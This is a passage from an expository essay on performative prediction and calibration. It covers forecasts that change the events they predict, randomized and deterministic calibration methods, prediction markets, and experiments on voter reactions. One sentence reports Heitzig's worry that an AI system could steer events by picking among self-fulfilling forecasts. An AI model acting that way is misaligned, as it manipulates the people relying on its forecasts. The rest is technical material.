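for every c in C, where |C| is the number of tests. The term R(n)/n is the average error that the algorithm may have left during the n rounds. The square root allows for luck in those rounds. Given everything that happened before, each observed error is an unbiased estimate of the error its rule would make on a fresh case, so the differences tend to cancel as n grows. Jumps in people's reactions do no harm, because the algorithm can already cope with an opponent who sees the forecast. But people must go on reacting to each figure as they did during the trial.

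One suitable algorithm, K29, keeps a score of past errors that gives more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the one at hand. A positive score means that events have been more frequent than forecast. If the score at a forecast of 1 is positive or zero, the algorithm forecasts 1. If the score at 0 is negative or zero, it forecasts 0. Otherwise the score changes sign somewhere between 0 and 1, and the algorithm searches for a forecast where it is zero. In each case the new error can't reinforce the accumulated one. For K29, R(n) is at most √(n|C|). With ten tests and δ = 5%, the whole bound comes to about 0.12 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.012 after a million. Actual errors may well be smaller, but with only a few hundred cases the bound is too large to be useful.

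K29 requires a continuous score, so its guarantee covers only tests that are continuous in p. No algorithm can remove this limit altogether. If a test equals 1 for reports below one half and −1 for all others, every weighted error against the threshold contrarian is at least 0.5, whatever lottery the forecaster uses.

### Best in hindsight

Passing a few continuous tests has a further consequence. Suppose a critic proposes a rival rule h and compares its squared errors with those of f on the same record. For any single case,

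(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(y − p)(p − h).

If f passes the tests c = p and c = h exactly, the last term averages zero and the rest can't be negative, so the rival can't do better. Perdomo proves the corresponding result with tolerances, and calls a rule *performatively stable* if no rival in a given class would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes that followed the rule's own forecasts.

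Stability rules out the crudest lotteries, such as an even mixture of 0% and 100%. Against the threshold contrarian, that mixture has a squared error of 1 every time, whereas forecasting 50% every day would have had a squared error of only 0.25 on the same record. The mixture of 49% and 50% has an average squared error of about 0.255, which a critic could barely improve on.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this to cases where the forecasting model also changes the features that people present, as when loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a bank's credit model. The result covers any online algorithm with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss ends up no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If an institution draws at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is nearly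 stable, however people react.

One of their examples is almost the threshold contrarian. A forecaster who refits only to the latest outcome publishes 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% without end. One who refits to the whole record publishes the running average of past outcomes. Against the contrarian as defined earlier, starting from 0%, the successive forecasts are

0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, ...

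and they crowd towards 50%, alternating between exactly 50% and a figure slightly below it. The forecaster has found the two-neighbour mixture without looking for it.

Farina and Perdomo's paper on deployments gives a short proof that nearly stable mixtures exist. The proof can be understood as a game in which the forecaster chooses a lottery over models and a critic chooses one fixed rival. If the critic had to name the rival first, the forecaster could use that model, and the two losses would be equal. A later, more general form of von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do essentially as well when the critic chooses second. The proof requires a convex loss, such as squared error. For one loss that isn't convex, they show that every mixture falls short of stability by at least a quarter.

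"Essentially" is needed because exact stability may be impossible. Against the threshold contrarian, every report has a squared error of at least 0.25, and any report below one half has more. If the event happens with overall frequency q, a critic who proposes q every day has an average squared error of q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. A lottery could match the critic only if q were one half, but then half of its reports would be below one half and have errors above 0.25. The forecaster can make the critic's advantage as small as desired by moving the two reports closer together, but can't eliminate it.

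### The price of a clean record

A good record in hindsight doesn't imply that the forecaster chose well, because the rival never had to face the reactions to its own forecasts. Perdomo shows how large the difference can be using the reaction function that appeared earlier, which makes every report wrong by one percentage point:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

Now let the forecaster draw evenly between 0.5 and 0.5 + α, where α is small. The event happens 51% of the time after the lower report and slightly more than 49% of the time after the higher one. For any test c,

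E[c(p)(y − p)] = 0.005 (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)).

If c is continuous, its two values approach each other as α shrinks and the average goes to zero, so the mixture passes every continuous test in the limit. But a test that equals 1 at exactly 0.5 and 0 everywhere else gives an average of 0.005 however small α is. An auditor who looks at the 50% days separately will always find that the event happened on 51% of them.

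Perdomo writes in an informal summary that a predictor in this example can be multicalibrated for "all bounded functions", but the formal theorem covers only bounded functions that are continuous in p. The narrower statement is correct, because the test that equals 1 for p ≤ 0.5 and −1 for p > 0.5 is bounded, and every lottery fails it by 0.01.

Even for continuous tests, the result depends on whether the test or the pair of reports is chosen first. The proof fixes a test and then brings the two reports closer together. If the forecaster instead has to commit to 50% and 50.1% first, an auditor can choose a continuous test that drops steeply from 1 to −1 between them, and again find an error of 0.01. One lottery can pass a whole family of tests if their steepness is limited. When no test changes by more than 0.1 for each percentage point of p, the mixture of 50% and 50.1% keeps every average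 below 0.0001. Kehrenberg and colleagues credit Perdomo with showing that perfectly calibrated predictions are possible, but in this example that is true only if the person checking pools nearby forecasts.

The mixture's squared error is about 0.25, since each forecast is close to one half and each outcome is 0 or 1. Publishing 0% every time would have a squared error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. Publishing 100% every time would have the same error. Reports near one half have the largest squared error, so a forecaster who cared about accuracy would not choose this mixture.

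Randomizing gains the forecaster very little. Always publishing 0% is also wrong by only one percentage point, so it passes every test with values between −1 and 1 at a tolerance of 0.01. Only a stricter tolerance forces the reports toward 50%. The test c = 1 requires about as many reports at or below one half as above it, and the test c = p then requires the averages of these two groups to be close. As the tolerance goes to zero, both groups must concentrate around 50%. The forecaster therefore removes a one-point error from the pooled record by publishing forecasts that leave people almost completely uncertain, even though an almost certain forecast was available.

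### Replacing the draw by its average

Publishing the average of the two reports would not help here, since it is also wrong by one point. Farina and Perdomo prove, in the paper on deployments, that when reactions have no jumps and aren't too strong, the mean of a mixture is at least as close to stable as the mixture itself. They assume a slightly stronger form of stability for the mixture, which their search method provides. For a single probability judged by squared error, "not too strong" means that changing the report by one point never changes the chance of the event by more than one point.

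The beachgoers who mostly ignored low figures, with r(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p², meet this condition. On a grid of whole percentages, the two neighbours are 54%, about 1.4 points too low, and 55%, about 0.1 points too high. The balancing lottery draws 55% on about 92% of days. Its average forecast is 54.9%, and if the council publishes that figure every day instead, the car park fills on 54.9% of days. The crude mixture of 0% and 100% also balances, but its average forecast is 46.7%, the figure that was already too low for these beachgoers.

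## Publishing a probability

A forecaster who publishes a single probability p can't balance a report that is too high against one that is too low, so p has to satisfy r(p) = p. The 1954 result guarantees that such a p exists when r is continuous. But r doesn't have to be continuous, because only downward jumps can prevent such a p from existing.

### Upward and downward jumps

Suppose a bank's depositors all panic at the same published probability of a run. If a newspaper publishes a probability below 50%, the actual chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, the actual chance is 80%. This reaction function jumps by 70 percentage points at 50%, but 10% and 80% are both self-consistent, since publishing either one makes it the actual chance.

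If a higher report never lowers the chance of the event, the reaction function has a fixed point, however many jumps it has. This follows from a more general theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) applies the theorem to players who commit in advance to how they will react to one another's actions. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes the theorem as requiring monotonicity instead of continuity.

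For a single probability, one argument covers both conditions. Let A be the set of reports p that are not too high, meaning r(p) ≥ p. A contains 0. Let c be the smallest number that no member of A exceeds. Suppose no report is self-consistent, so that r(c) is either above or below c.

If r(c) > c, the graph drops through the diagonal immediately to the right of c, because every report above c lies outside A and the chance that follows it is therefore lower than the report. If r(c) < c, then c is not in A, but A has members arbitrarily close below c, where the chance is at least as high as the report, so the graph drops through the diagonal on reaching c.

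So a graph with no fixed point must jump down across the diagonal somewhere. Continuous functions and functions that never decrease can't do this. The threshold contrarian's graph does it at one half. A downward jump that stays on one side of the diagonal doesn't rule out a fixed point. For example, if the chance of a full car park jumped down from 90% to 60% when the published figure passed 20%, the graph would still be above the diagonal and could cross it without a jump at a higher published figure.

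Rising reaction functions often have several fixed points, as in the newspaper's forecast of a bank run. Heitzig worries that an AI system could steer events by choosing among them, and proposes that it use a fixed rule to report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of it, or none of it, as their own answer.

Such a set exists for any reaction function, but it may give very little information. Suppose that the authorities in the Covid-19 example respond to the midpoint of whatever set they adopt, and do nothing if they adopt no forecast. The set consisting of 0% and 100% then meets Heitzig's condition. Many infections follow if the authorities adopt only the 0% or nothing, and few follow if they adopt the 100% or both figures. The report is therefore correct, but the public learns from it only that many infections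 are either certain or impossible.

### Where the chance comes from

There is another obstacle besides the threshold contrarian's jump. The published number alone determines what the authorities do, and their action determines whether there are many infections. So r(p) is always 0 or 1, and only reports of 0% and 100% could be right. A forecast of 40%, for example, can't be right if the event always follows it or never does. The same is true for any responder who follows a fixed rule, however complicated.

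For a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to be right, something besides the published number has to vary from one occasion to the next, or at least be unknown to the forecaster. Differences between people's limits may not be enough. Suppose that 1,000 drivers consider the small road after the concert, with limits spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each takes the road if the published chance of a jam is below his or her limit, so publishing p puts 1,000(1 − p) cars on it. If the road jams whenever there are more than 400 cars, the chance of a jam is 100% after any report below 60% and 0% after any other, even though the number of cars changes gradually with p.

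Now suppose that farm traffic also uses the road, so that the number of concert cars it can carry varies evenly between 200 and 600 from one night to another. For reports between 40% and 80%, the chance of a jam becomes

r(p) = (1,000(1 − p) − 200)/400 = 2 − 2.5p,

and the self-consistent report is 4/7, or about 57%. The varying farm traffic would not have been enough by itself either. If all the drivers had the same limit, the road would get either 1,000 cars or none, and the farm traffic would make no difference.

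Responders may also have private information. Suppose that the authorities adjust the published probability by up to twenty points in either direction, using hospital reports that the forecaster can't see, and impose distancing if the adjusted figure is at least 50%. If every adjustment in that range is equally likely and carries no other information about infections, then r(p) = (0.7 − p)/0.4 for published probabilities between 30% and 70%, and a published 50% is correct. An official who has seen the hospital reports already knows what will happen, but the chance is 50% for everyone else. Harsanyi likewise traced the randomness in mixed strategies to facts that one player can see and the other can't.

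The responders could also randomize. If the authorities toss a coin whenever the published probability is exactly 50%, then r(1/2) = 1/2 and the threshold contrarian has a fixed point. Kakutani's fixed point theorem gives the general version, in which indifferent responders may use any odds. But authorities who don't mind which policy they follow have no particular reason to use a fair coin, and a forecast of 49.9% would still be followed by many infections every time.

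When the forecaster draws a report at random, by contrast, the uncertainty comes from the draw. Against the threshold contrarian, randomizing between reports of 49% and 50% makes the event happen about half the time, but no uncertainty remains once people hear the report. A driver who reads that the small road has a 57% chance of jamming is still uncertain, because the forecast doesn't reveal how much farm traffic there is.

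### A fixed point too delicate to publish

A fixed point can exist and still be of little use. Suppose the forecast is the probability that any given driver at the concert will take the small road. Each driver takes it only if the published figure is below his or her own limit, and the share of drivers with limits above p is

r(p) = 1 / (1 + exp((p − 0.3)/s)).

Here the forecast is about a driver picked at random, so differences between drivers are enough to make the outcome random. Half of the drivers have limits above 30%, and s measures how widely the limits are spread. The middle half of the drivers have limits between about 19% and 41% when s = 0.1, and between about 29% and 31% when s = 0.01.

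Both functions are continuous and always falling, so each has exactly one fixed point, at about 35.8% for the varied crowd and about 30.8% for the uniform one.

| Published figure | Share who take the road, s = 0.1 | Share who take the road, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 30.8% | 48% | 31% |
| 31% | 48% | 27% |
| 35% | 38% | under 1% |
| 36% | 35% | under 1% |
| 40% | 27% | under 1% |

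With the varied crowd, a forecaster who rounds to the nearest whole percentage publishes 36% and is wrong by less than one point. With the uniform crowd, half the drivers take the road if the forecaster publishes 30%, and about 27% do if the forecaster publishes 31%. No whole percentage is right, so a forecaster restricted to whole percentages has much the same problem as one who faces a real jump. The forecaster could choose between 30% and 31% at random, but that would be using the other remedy, randomization.

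The size of the error depends on how steep r is. If r falls by k points for every point added to the report, a report δ points above the fixed point is too high by about (1 + k)δ, because the report is δ higher and r is about kδ lower. At the fixed points above, k is about 2.3 for the varied crowd and about 21 for the uniform one. To keep the error under one point with the uniform crowd, the forecaster must publish a figure within about a twentieth of a point of the fixed point.

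The forecaster has to know the crowd just as precisely. If the uniform crowd's limits were centred on 31% rather than 30%, a published 30.8% would lead 55% of drivers to take the road, instead of the 31% the forecaster expected. A forecaster is unlikely to know a crowd's limits to within one percentage point, so publishing extra decimal places would not solve the problem.

The forecaster also cannot always find the fixed point by publishing the latest outcome as the next forecast. This worked for the mild contrarians at the beginning, but with the varied crowd a first report of 30% is followed by 50%, 12%, 86% and then less than 1%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for repeated correction to converge. For a single probability judged by squared error, it requires that r change by less than one point for every point of change in the report. If the reaction is steeper, the forecaster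 can instead correct only part of the error each time. With the varied crowd, correcting three tenths of the error takes the report from 30% to 36% and then to 35.8%.

When r rises instead, repeated correction can fail to reach a fixed point even though publishing a figure close to it causes little error. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, a newspaper that publishes 61% instead of 60% is wrong by only about a fifth of a percentage point. But if it keeps replacing its figure with the resulting chance of a run, the figure gradually rises to 90%.

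### Correct predictions in a market

In a market, a public prediction can also change what traders know. Jordan found that in an economy where people trade goods under uncertainty and believe the public prediction, a correct prediction may require a very narrow class of data. To be statistically correct, the prediction must give the right probabilities for the possible outcomes, but it needn't name the one that occurs.

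More data can make a correct prediction impossible, as an invented market for diesel shows. Fruit growers know whether the summer will be dry. In dry summers they buy more diesel for their pumps, which raises the price from £10 to £11. In wet summers they buy less, and the price falls to £9. The owners of river boats don't know what the summer will be like. If they did, they would buy more diesel in wet summers, when the river is high enough for their boats, and less in dry ones. Suppose this would exactly cancel the effect of the growers' purchases on the price.

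A forecaster who knows the season might publish £11 before a dry summer and £9 before a wet one. The boat owners would then learn the season from the forecast and adjust their purchases, and the price would be £10 in both cases. If the forecaster published £10 every year, the boat owners would learn nothing, and the price would be £11 in dry summers and £9 in wet ones. Either way the forecast is wrong. But if wet and dry summers are equally common, a forecaster who ignored the season could publish an even chance of £9 and £11 every year. This forecast would be correct because it uses so little data that the boat owners learn nothing from it.

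Jordan reached a related conclusion in *Expectations equilibrium and informational efficiency for stochastic environments*, where he describes a market as a process in which traders exchange messages. He found that in a competitive market, expectations based on these messages can generally be consistent with what happens. If traders see only a condensed version of the messages, that general guarantee holds only when the condensed version never changes and so carries no information.

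Consistent expectations may still be common despite these failures. Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, review markets in which traders draw conclusions from prices, and give a simple example where no equilibrium exists. But they report that in smooth economies that meet some further conditions, equilibria in which prices reveal all the traders' information exist in all but exceptional cases.

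The diesel market is exceptional because the two groups cancel each other out exactly. If the boat owners' purchases offset only nine tenths of the effect, a forecaster who knew the season could publish £10.10 before dry summers and £9.90 before wet ones, and both forecasts would be correct. But if the forecaster rounded to whole pounds, the forecast would be £10 every year, the boat owners would learn nothing from it, and the price would again be £11 or £9.

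### How people react to published probabilities

Whether real reactions are smooth enough for a forecaster to publish a self-consistent figure depends largely on what people take the figure to mean. In July 2026, Tufts Now's *Could Prediction Markets Replace Election Polling* (2026) reported that a poll of the Senate race in Maine had the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46%, while bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a Democratic win at 68%. Both figures describe a fairly close race, but a reader who takes 68% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide.

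*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports an experiment on how people read vote-share projections and win probabilities. In the experiment, 4,151 Americans saw a projection for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, which ranged from 45% to 55%. Others saw the equivalent probability of winning, which ranged from 13% to 87%, and others saw both.

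| What respondents saw | Average expected vote share | Average stated likelihood of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a much bigger victory, though the two projections were equivalent. They were also more certain who would win, especially when their own candidate was ahead. But the likelihood they reported was on average seventeen points below the 87% they were shown. Some confused the probability with the vote share. Among those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of it.

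Readers who shrink a published 87% to 70% don't necessarily create a problem for the forecaster, because the reaction function describes how people respond to the published figure, however they interpret it. Shrinking makes the function flatter. Differences in how readers interpret the figure also help smooth the function, as long as the mix of interpretations stays the same.

Westwood and colleagues studied behaviour with a game played by 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, a player belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw projected vote shares and probabilities of winning, which the researchers had chosen at random.

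Players voted less often as the published probability moved away from 50%. Compared with 50%, a probability of 30% or 70% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a probability of 10% or 90% lowered it by 6.9 points. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

Players voted gradually less often as the odds became more lopsided. Under the game's rules, players who cared only about money should have stopped voting abruptly outside a very narrow band around even odds, because voting pays only if the chance of casting the deciding vote is above 25%. However, the researchers estimated the effect with a straight line, so the smooth decline suggested by the figures of 3.4 and 6.9 is partly an assumption of their method.

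A small effect on turnout can also have a large effect on who wins. Suppose that a candidate has the support of 52% of the electorate, that 70% of both sides would normally vote, and that the forecaster's error about her final share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. If no one reacts to the forecast, her chance of winning is about 84%. Now suppose that only her supporters react, at the rate found in the game. Publishing 84% lowers their turnout by about six points, which reduces her expected share to just under 50% and her chance of winning to about 47%. The self-consistent forecast is about 68%, and near that level each extra point published lowers her chance by slightly more than a point.

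If both sides reacted equally, her share of the vote and her chance of winning wouldn't change. The game fits this second case better, since Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players reacted differently when their team was ahead. The survey fits unequal reactions better, because a probability made people more certain mainly when their own candidate led.

Field studies have mostly found weaker reactions. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on prediction markets, describes an experiment by Enos and Fowler after a Massachusetts legislative race ended in a tie. Before the rerun, they told randomly chosen voters how close the first vote had been, and this barely changed turnout. In other large experiments, seeing different poll results changed how close people thought the race was, but hardly changed whether they voted. The essay's author discloses consulting income from an investor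 in the market operator Kalshi.

The effect may be larger when the result seems settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was twelve percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Perhaps voters react only slightly to changes in the probability over most of its range and much more strongly near 0% and 100%, but these studies differ too much in other ways to establish that.

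Individual decisions are often yes or no. Westwood and colleagues remark that most of us would take an umbrella if forecasters gave a 35% chance of rain. Someone who does so would leave it at home at some lower probability. If that threshold differs from person to person, the share of a crowd that takes umbrellas can still change gradually as the forecast changes.

Prediction markets now show probabilities to far more voters. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which market odds shifted voters' views of which candidates were electable, but this does not show that the odds changed votes. Before the November 2026 US midterms, experts quoted in *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026) worried that voters would trust the odds too much and blame fraud if the results differed from them.

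Traders on these markets have a reason to look for a self-consistent figure, because they lose money if they ignore how people will react to the price. *When Predictions Become News* describes how this could work. If traders expect the favourite's lead to make her supporters complacent and keep them at home, they will sell, and her price will move back towards 50%. A price can also be misleading for a time. In October 2012, a large order on the market Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price from about 41 to 49 cents, but the price quickly fell back.

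People may ignore a brief change in the odds. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that odds affect events most when a change lasts and many traders are behind it. After the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Trump's price on Polymarket rose by 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. After the July attempt to assassinate him, the price rose by about the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko combines such features into an index and proposes that odds affect behaviour only when the index passes a threshold, so the reaction would be stepped. But Nechepurenko infers the effects from the index and doesn't measure what donors or politicians did, so the threshold remains a conjecture.

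Nechepurenko also argues that donors, party officials and journalists react to odds much more than voters do. If so, the smooth reactions of large groups of voters may be a poor guide to how a published forecast affects the outcome. After the June debate, the odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. A forecast of his withdrawal could influence a few dozen donors and party leaders, but the decision was Biden's alone, so the response was not smoothed by averaging over many people with different thresholds.

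## Whether the public sees the draw before it acts

So far, we have assumed that a given forecast has the same effect every time. But someone who controls an outcome alone, as Biden controlled his withdrawal, could react differently from one day to the next, and could study the forecaster's method to defeat it. Researchers model this as a game between a forecaster and an imaginary rain-maker, who decides each day whether it will rain. A forecaster who can keep a good record against the rain-maker can keep one for any sequence of rainy and dry days.

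### The calibration game

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes two versions of the game. Each day, the forecaster chooses a probability of rain and the rain-maker chooses whether it rains, both knowing all the earlier forecasts and weather. In the standard game they choose at the same time. In the leaky game the rain-maker learns the forecast, called a *leaked forecast*, before choosing.

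The forecaster wants a low *calibration score*, which is the average gap between the forecasts and the frequencies of rain that follow them:

K = Σ (n(c)/T) |a(c) − c|.

Here T is the number of days, n(c) is the number of days with forecast c, and a(c) is the share of those days on which it rained. In the earlier weather example, if the 200 forecasts of 30% were 15 points too low and the 50 forecasts of 80% exactly right, the score is (200/250) × 15 = 12 percentage points.

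A deterministic forecasting method turns the past record into a single forecast for the next day. In 1985, Oakes and Dawid showed in separate papers that no such method is calibrated against every sequence of weather. For each such method, V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, gives a sequence on which it is not calibrated, where rain falls on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%.

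This is the threshold contrarian's rule, so the calibration score never falls below 50 points. But the rain-maker no longer needs to see the forecast, because anyone who knows a deterministic method and the past record can calculate what it will forecast next. Sealing the forecast in an envelope until evening therefore wouldn't help. A different deterministic method would pass on this sequence but fail on another.

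### Keeping the draw hidden

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can make the expected calibration score as small as desired in the long run, whatever the rain-maker does and without knowing anything about the weather. The rain-maker may know the forecaster's method, the whole record and the odds of each possible forecast for today, but must choose the weather before learning which forecast the forecaster has drawn.

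The simplest proofs use von Neumann's minimax theorem. V'yugin presents one, due to Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer, that considers one day at a time. Suppose that the past record gives each possible forecast p a stake S(p), and that the forecaster loses S(p)(y − p) today, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the rain-maker had to announce a chance of rain q first, the forecaster could simply forecast q. The average loss would be

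q S(q)(1 − q) + (1 − q) S(q)(0 − q) = 0.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't know q. But the minimax theorem implies that, when both players may randomize, the forecaster does no worse by moving without knowing q. Some lottery over forecasts must therefore keep the average loss close to zero whether it rains or stays dry. The loss may not be exactly zero, because the theorem requires a finite list of forecasts and q may lie between two of them.

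Sergiu Hart's 1995 argument, written up in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), treats the whole run of days as a single game whose payoff is the final calibration score. If the forecaster knew the rain-maker's entire strategy, he could work out the chance of rain each morning and publish it, rounded to the nearest available figure. Over enough days, his score would be low. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomized strategy does as well against every rain-maker. *Calibeating* notes that proofs of this kind show that a good strategy exists but don't construct it.

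A small error remains even if the rain-maker never sees the draw. V'yugin considers a forecaster whose possible forecasts are always at least some distance Δ apart, and a rain-maker who knows only the odds of each forecast. If a forecast above 50% is more likely than not, the rain-maker keeps the day dry, and otherwise he makes it rain. Then, for either the forecasts above 50% or the rest, the total error divided by the total number of days keeps returning to at least Δ/4. This is a quarter of a percentage point for forecasts in whole percentages, and less for a finer grid, whereas the rain-maker can force an error of 50 points on a deterministic forecaster.

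### Forecast hedging

The explicit method that Foster and Hart later gave, which draws one of two neighbouring forecasts according to their past errors, is an example of what they call *forecast hedging*. Suppose that the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and has this record:

- He has forecast 40% on 50 days. That implied 20 rainy days, but there were 26, an excess of 6.
- He has forecast 50% on 40 days. That also implied 20 rainy days, but there were only 17, a shortfall of 3.

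He now draws 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the average of the two counts, 6 × 1/3 − 3 × 2/3, is zero. Before today, the squares of the two counts add up to 36 + 9 = 45. If he draws 40% and it rains, the excess grows from 6 to 6.6. If he draws 50% and it rains, the shortfall shrinks from 3 to 2.5. The new sums of squares are as follows.

| Forecast drawn | If it rains | If it stays dry |
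|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52.6 | 40.4 |
| 50% | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| Average over the draw | 45.7 | 45.6 |

A rain-maker who must choose the weather before the draw can raise the sum by only about 0.7 on average, and the choice makes almost no difference. On a fine grid, increases this small keep the long-run calibration score close to zero. By counting slightly differently, Foster and Hart reduce the score to half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or half a percentage point for whole percentages. No method restricted to that grid can guarantee a lower score. For example, if each day independently has a 0.5% chance of rain, every whole percentage is at least half a point off.

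Suppose the rain-maker sees the draw before he acts. He makes it rain after seeing 40% and keeps the day dry after seeing 50%. The sum becomes 52.6 or 48.3, for an average of 49.7, so it rises about seven times as fast as before. The forecaster had set up the draw so that rain would increase one error and reduce the other, but each forecast's error now grows every time it is used, because the rain-maker can always choose the weather that increases it. Perdomo's randomized predictor, which people may see before they react, avoids this problem only by using continuous tests and assuming that each report keeps having the same effect.

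Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the method repairs the past record without predicting anything. They add that good calibration is therefore less impressive than it looks. The election and sports site FiveThirtyEight reported in 2019 that it had given events a 10% chance in nearly 108,000 forecasts, and that those events had happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart say calibration for yes-or-no events is easy enough that nobody should be surprised to see it, though they don't suggest that the site's forecasters hedged on purpose.

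### Pooling nearby forecasts

A forecaster whose draws leak, or who doesn't want to randomize, can still meet a weaker standard. Foster and Hart's 2018 paper gives an example with 300 days. The forecast was 30.01% on 200 days, and it rained on 10 of them. The forecast was 29.99% on the other 100 days, and it rained on 80 of them. The first forecast was 25 points too high and the second 50 points too low, which gives a calibration score of about 33 points. But all the forecasts were close to 30%, and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or exactly 30%.

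Smooth calibration, which gives nearby forecasts partial weight, lets such errors cancel. Suppose the weight falls evenly from 1 for an identical forecast to 0 for one that is a full percentage point away. When the auditor checks 30.01%, each day with a 29.99% forecast then counts as 0.98 of a day. The weighted share of rainy days is

(10 + 0.98 × 80) / (200 + 0.98 × 100) ≈ 29.7%,

and the same calculation for 29.99% gives about 30.3%. The smoothed score is about a third of a percentage point, a hundredth of the ordinary one.

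A forecaster can easily meet this standard against the threshold contrarian by publishing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The contrarian makes the odd days dry and the even days rainy, so it rains half the time, which is close to every forecast. This schedule works only against that opponent, but Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can guarantee smooth calibration against every rain-maker, including one who sees each forecast first. Their method uses data from only a fixed number of recent days, and its forecasts can all lie on a finite grid.

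In that result, the forecaster must choose in advance a target error and a limit on how steeply the auditor's weights may fall. *Continuous calibration*, from the 2021 paper, removes this requirement. One deterministic method brings the error to zero for every continuous way of grouping forecasts, though it may take longer for some groupings than for others.

The forecaster with the excess of 6 and the shortfall of 3 can use the same idea. Suppose these counts belong to two overlapping groups centred on 40% and 50%, and any forecast between those values is split between the groups. Instead of drawing 40% or 50% at random, the forecaster publishes 46.7%, which is assigned 1/3 to the lower group and 2/3 to the upper. If it rains, the forecast is 53.3 percentage points too low. A third of this error raises the excess from 6 to 6.18, and two thirds reduce the shortfall from 3 to 2.64. The sum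 of their squares rises from 45 to 45.16. If it stays dry, the sum rises to 45.12.

The published 46.7% is the average of the lottery it replaces, and the weights 1/3 and 2/3 are the lottery's odds. The hedge now works every day, whereas before it worked only on average over the draw. The rain-maker gains nothing by reading the forecast, because either kind of weather does almost no harm to the record. More generally, each day adds at most 1 to the sum of squares, whatever the weather. With eleven overlapping groups centred on 0%, 10%, ..., 100%, the pooled score after T days is therefore at most √(11/T), which is about 3.3 percentage points after 10,000 days and a third of a point after a million.

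For yes-or-no events, the forecaster can find the right figure by repeatedly halving an interval, as Perdomo and Recht do.

### What pooling costs

Smooth calibration doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate. Against the threshold contrarian, forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% are each still about 50 points wrong. Foster and Hart argue that this does little harm to people who use the forecasts. They imagine a traveller in a strange city deciding whether to unpack her umbrella. If she carries it only when the chance of rain is above 70%, she will leave it packed on all the days with forecasts near 50% and get wet on half of them, as those forecasts would lead her to expect.

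A traveller whose threshold is exactly 50% does much worse, carrying her umbrella on every dry day and leaving it behind on every rainy one. Foster and Hart suggest that people should switch gradually, choosing at random between the two actions when the forecast is near their threshold. If she tosses a coin whenever the forecast is close to 50%, she makes the right choice about half the time. The argument is sound for people who respond gradually, but many institutions apply sharp cutoffs to published figures, and the errors that pooling hides could fall exactly at those cutoffs.

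There is a compensating benefit if the reaction function is fixed and continuous. The event then follows forecasts near p about r(p) of the time, so nearby forecasts have nearly the same error, and those errors can't cancel. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster who remains smoothly calibrated when forecasts leak must therefore publish approximate fixed points most of the time. For the small road, with r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the published figures would settle near 60%. The operators wouldn't need to know the reaction function or how much drivers believe the forecast, but they would need a long record and drivers whose habits don't change.

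Foster and Hart contrast two families of methods, which differ in the theorem that provides each day's forecast.

| | Minimax methods | Fixed-point methods |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster does | Draws a forecast at random | Calculates a single forecast |
| When past errors offset new ones | On average over the draw | Every day |
| What the forecaster can guarantee | Ordinary calibration, to any accuracy | Smooth or continuous calibration |
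| If the rain-maker sees the forecast first | The guarantee fails | The guarantee holds |

The fixed-point methods are also harder to compute when a forecast covers many quantities at once. The daily minimax problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Finding fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions requires solving problems in a class called PPAD. Foster and Hart write that researchers believe no comparably fast general method exists for that class.

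A forecaster can get some of both guarantees by drawing only between two very close forecasts, such as 29.99% and 30.01%. These forecasts can meet the ordinary standard to within a small error as long as the draw stays hidden, and they still meet the smooth standard if it leaks.

The difference also matters in repeated games where players respond to forecasts of one another's moves. If each player privately draws calibrated forecasts and responds as well as possible, play averaged over time approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players act as if a mediator had given each of them private advice that none could gain by ignoring. If all the players instead respond to the same deterministic, continuously calibrated forecast, and all know it, the forecast can stay accurate only if it is close to their responses. Play in most rounds is therefore close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which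 no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

### When revealing the draw helps

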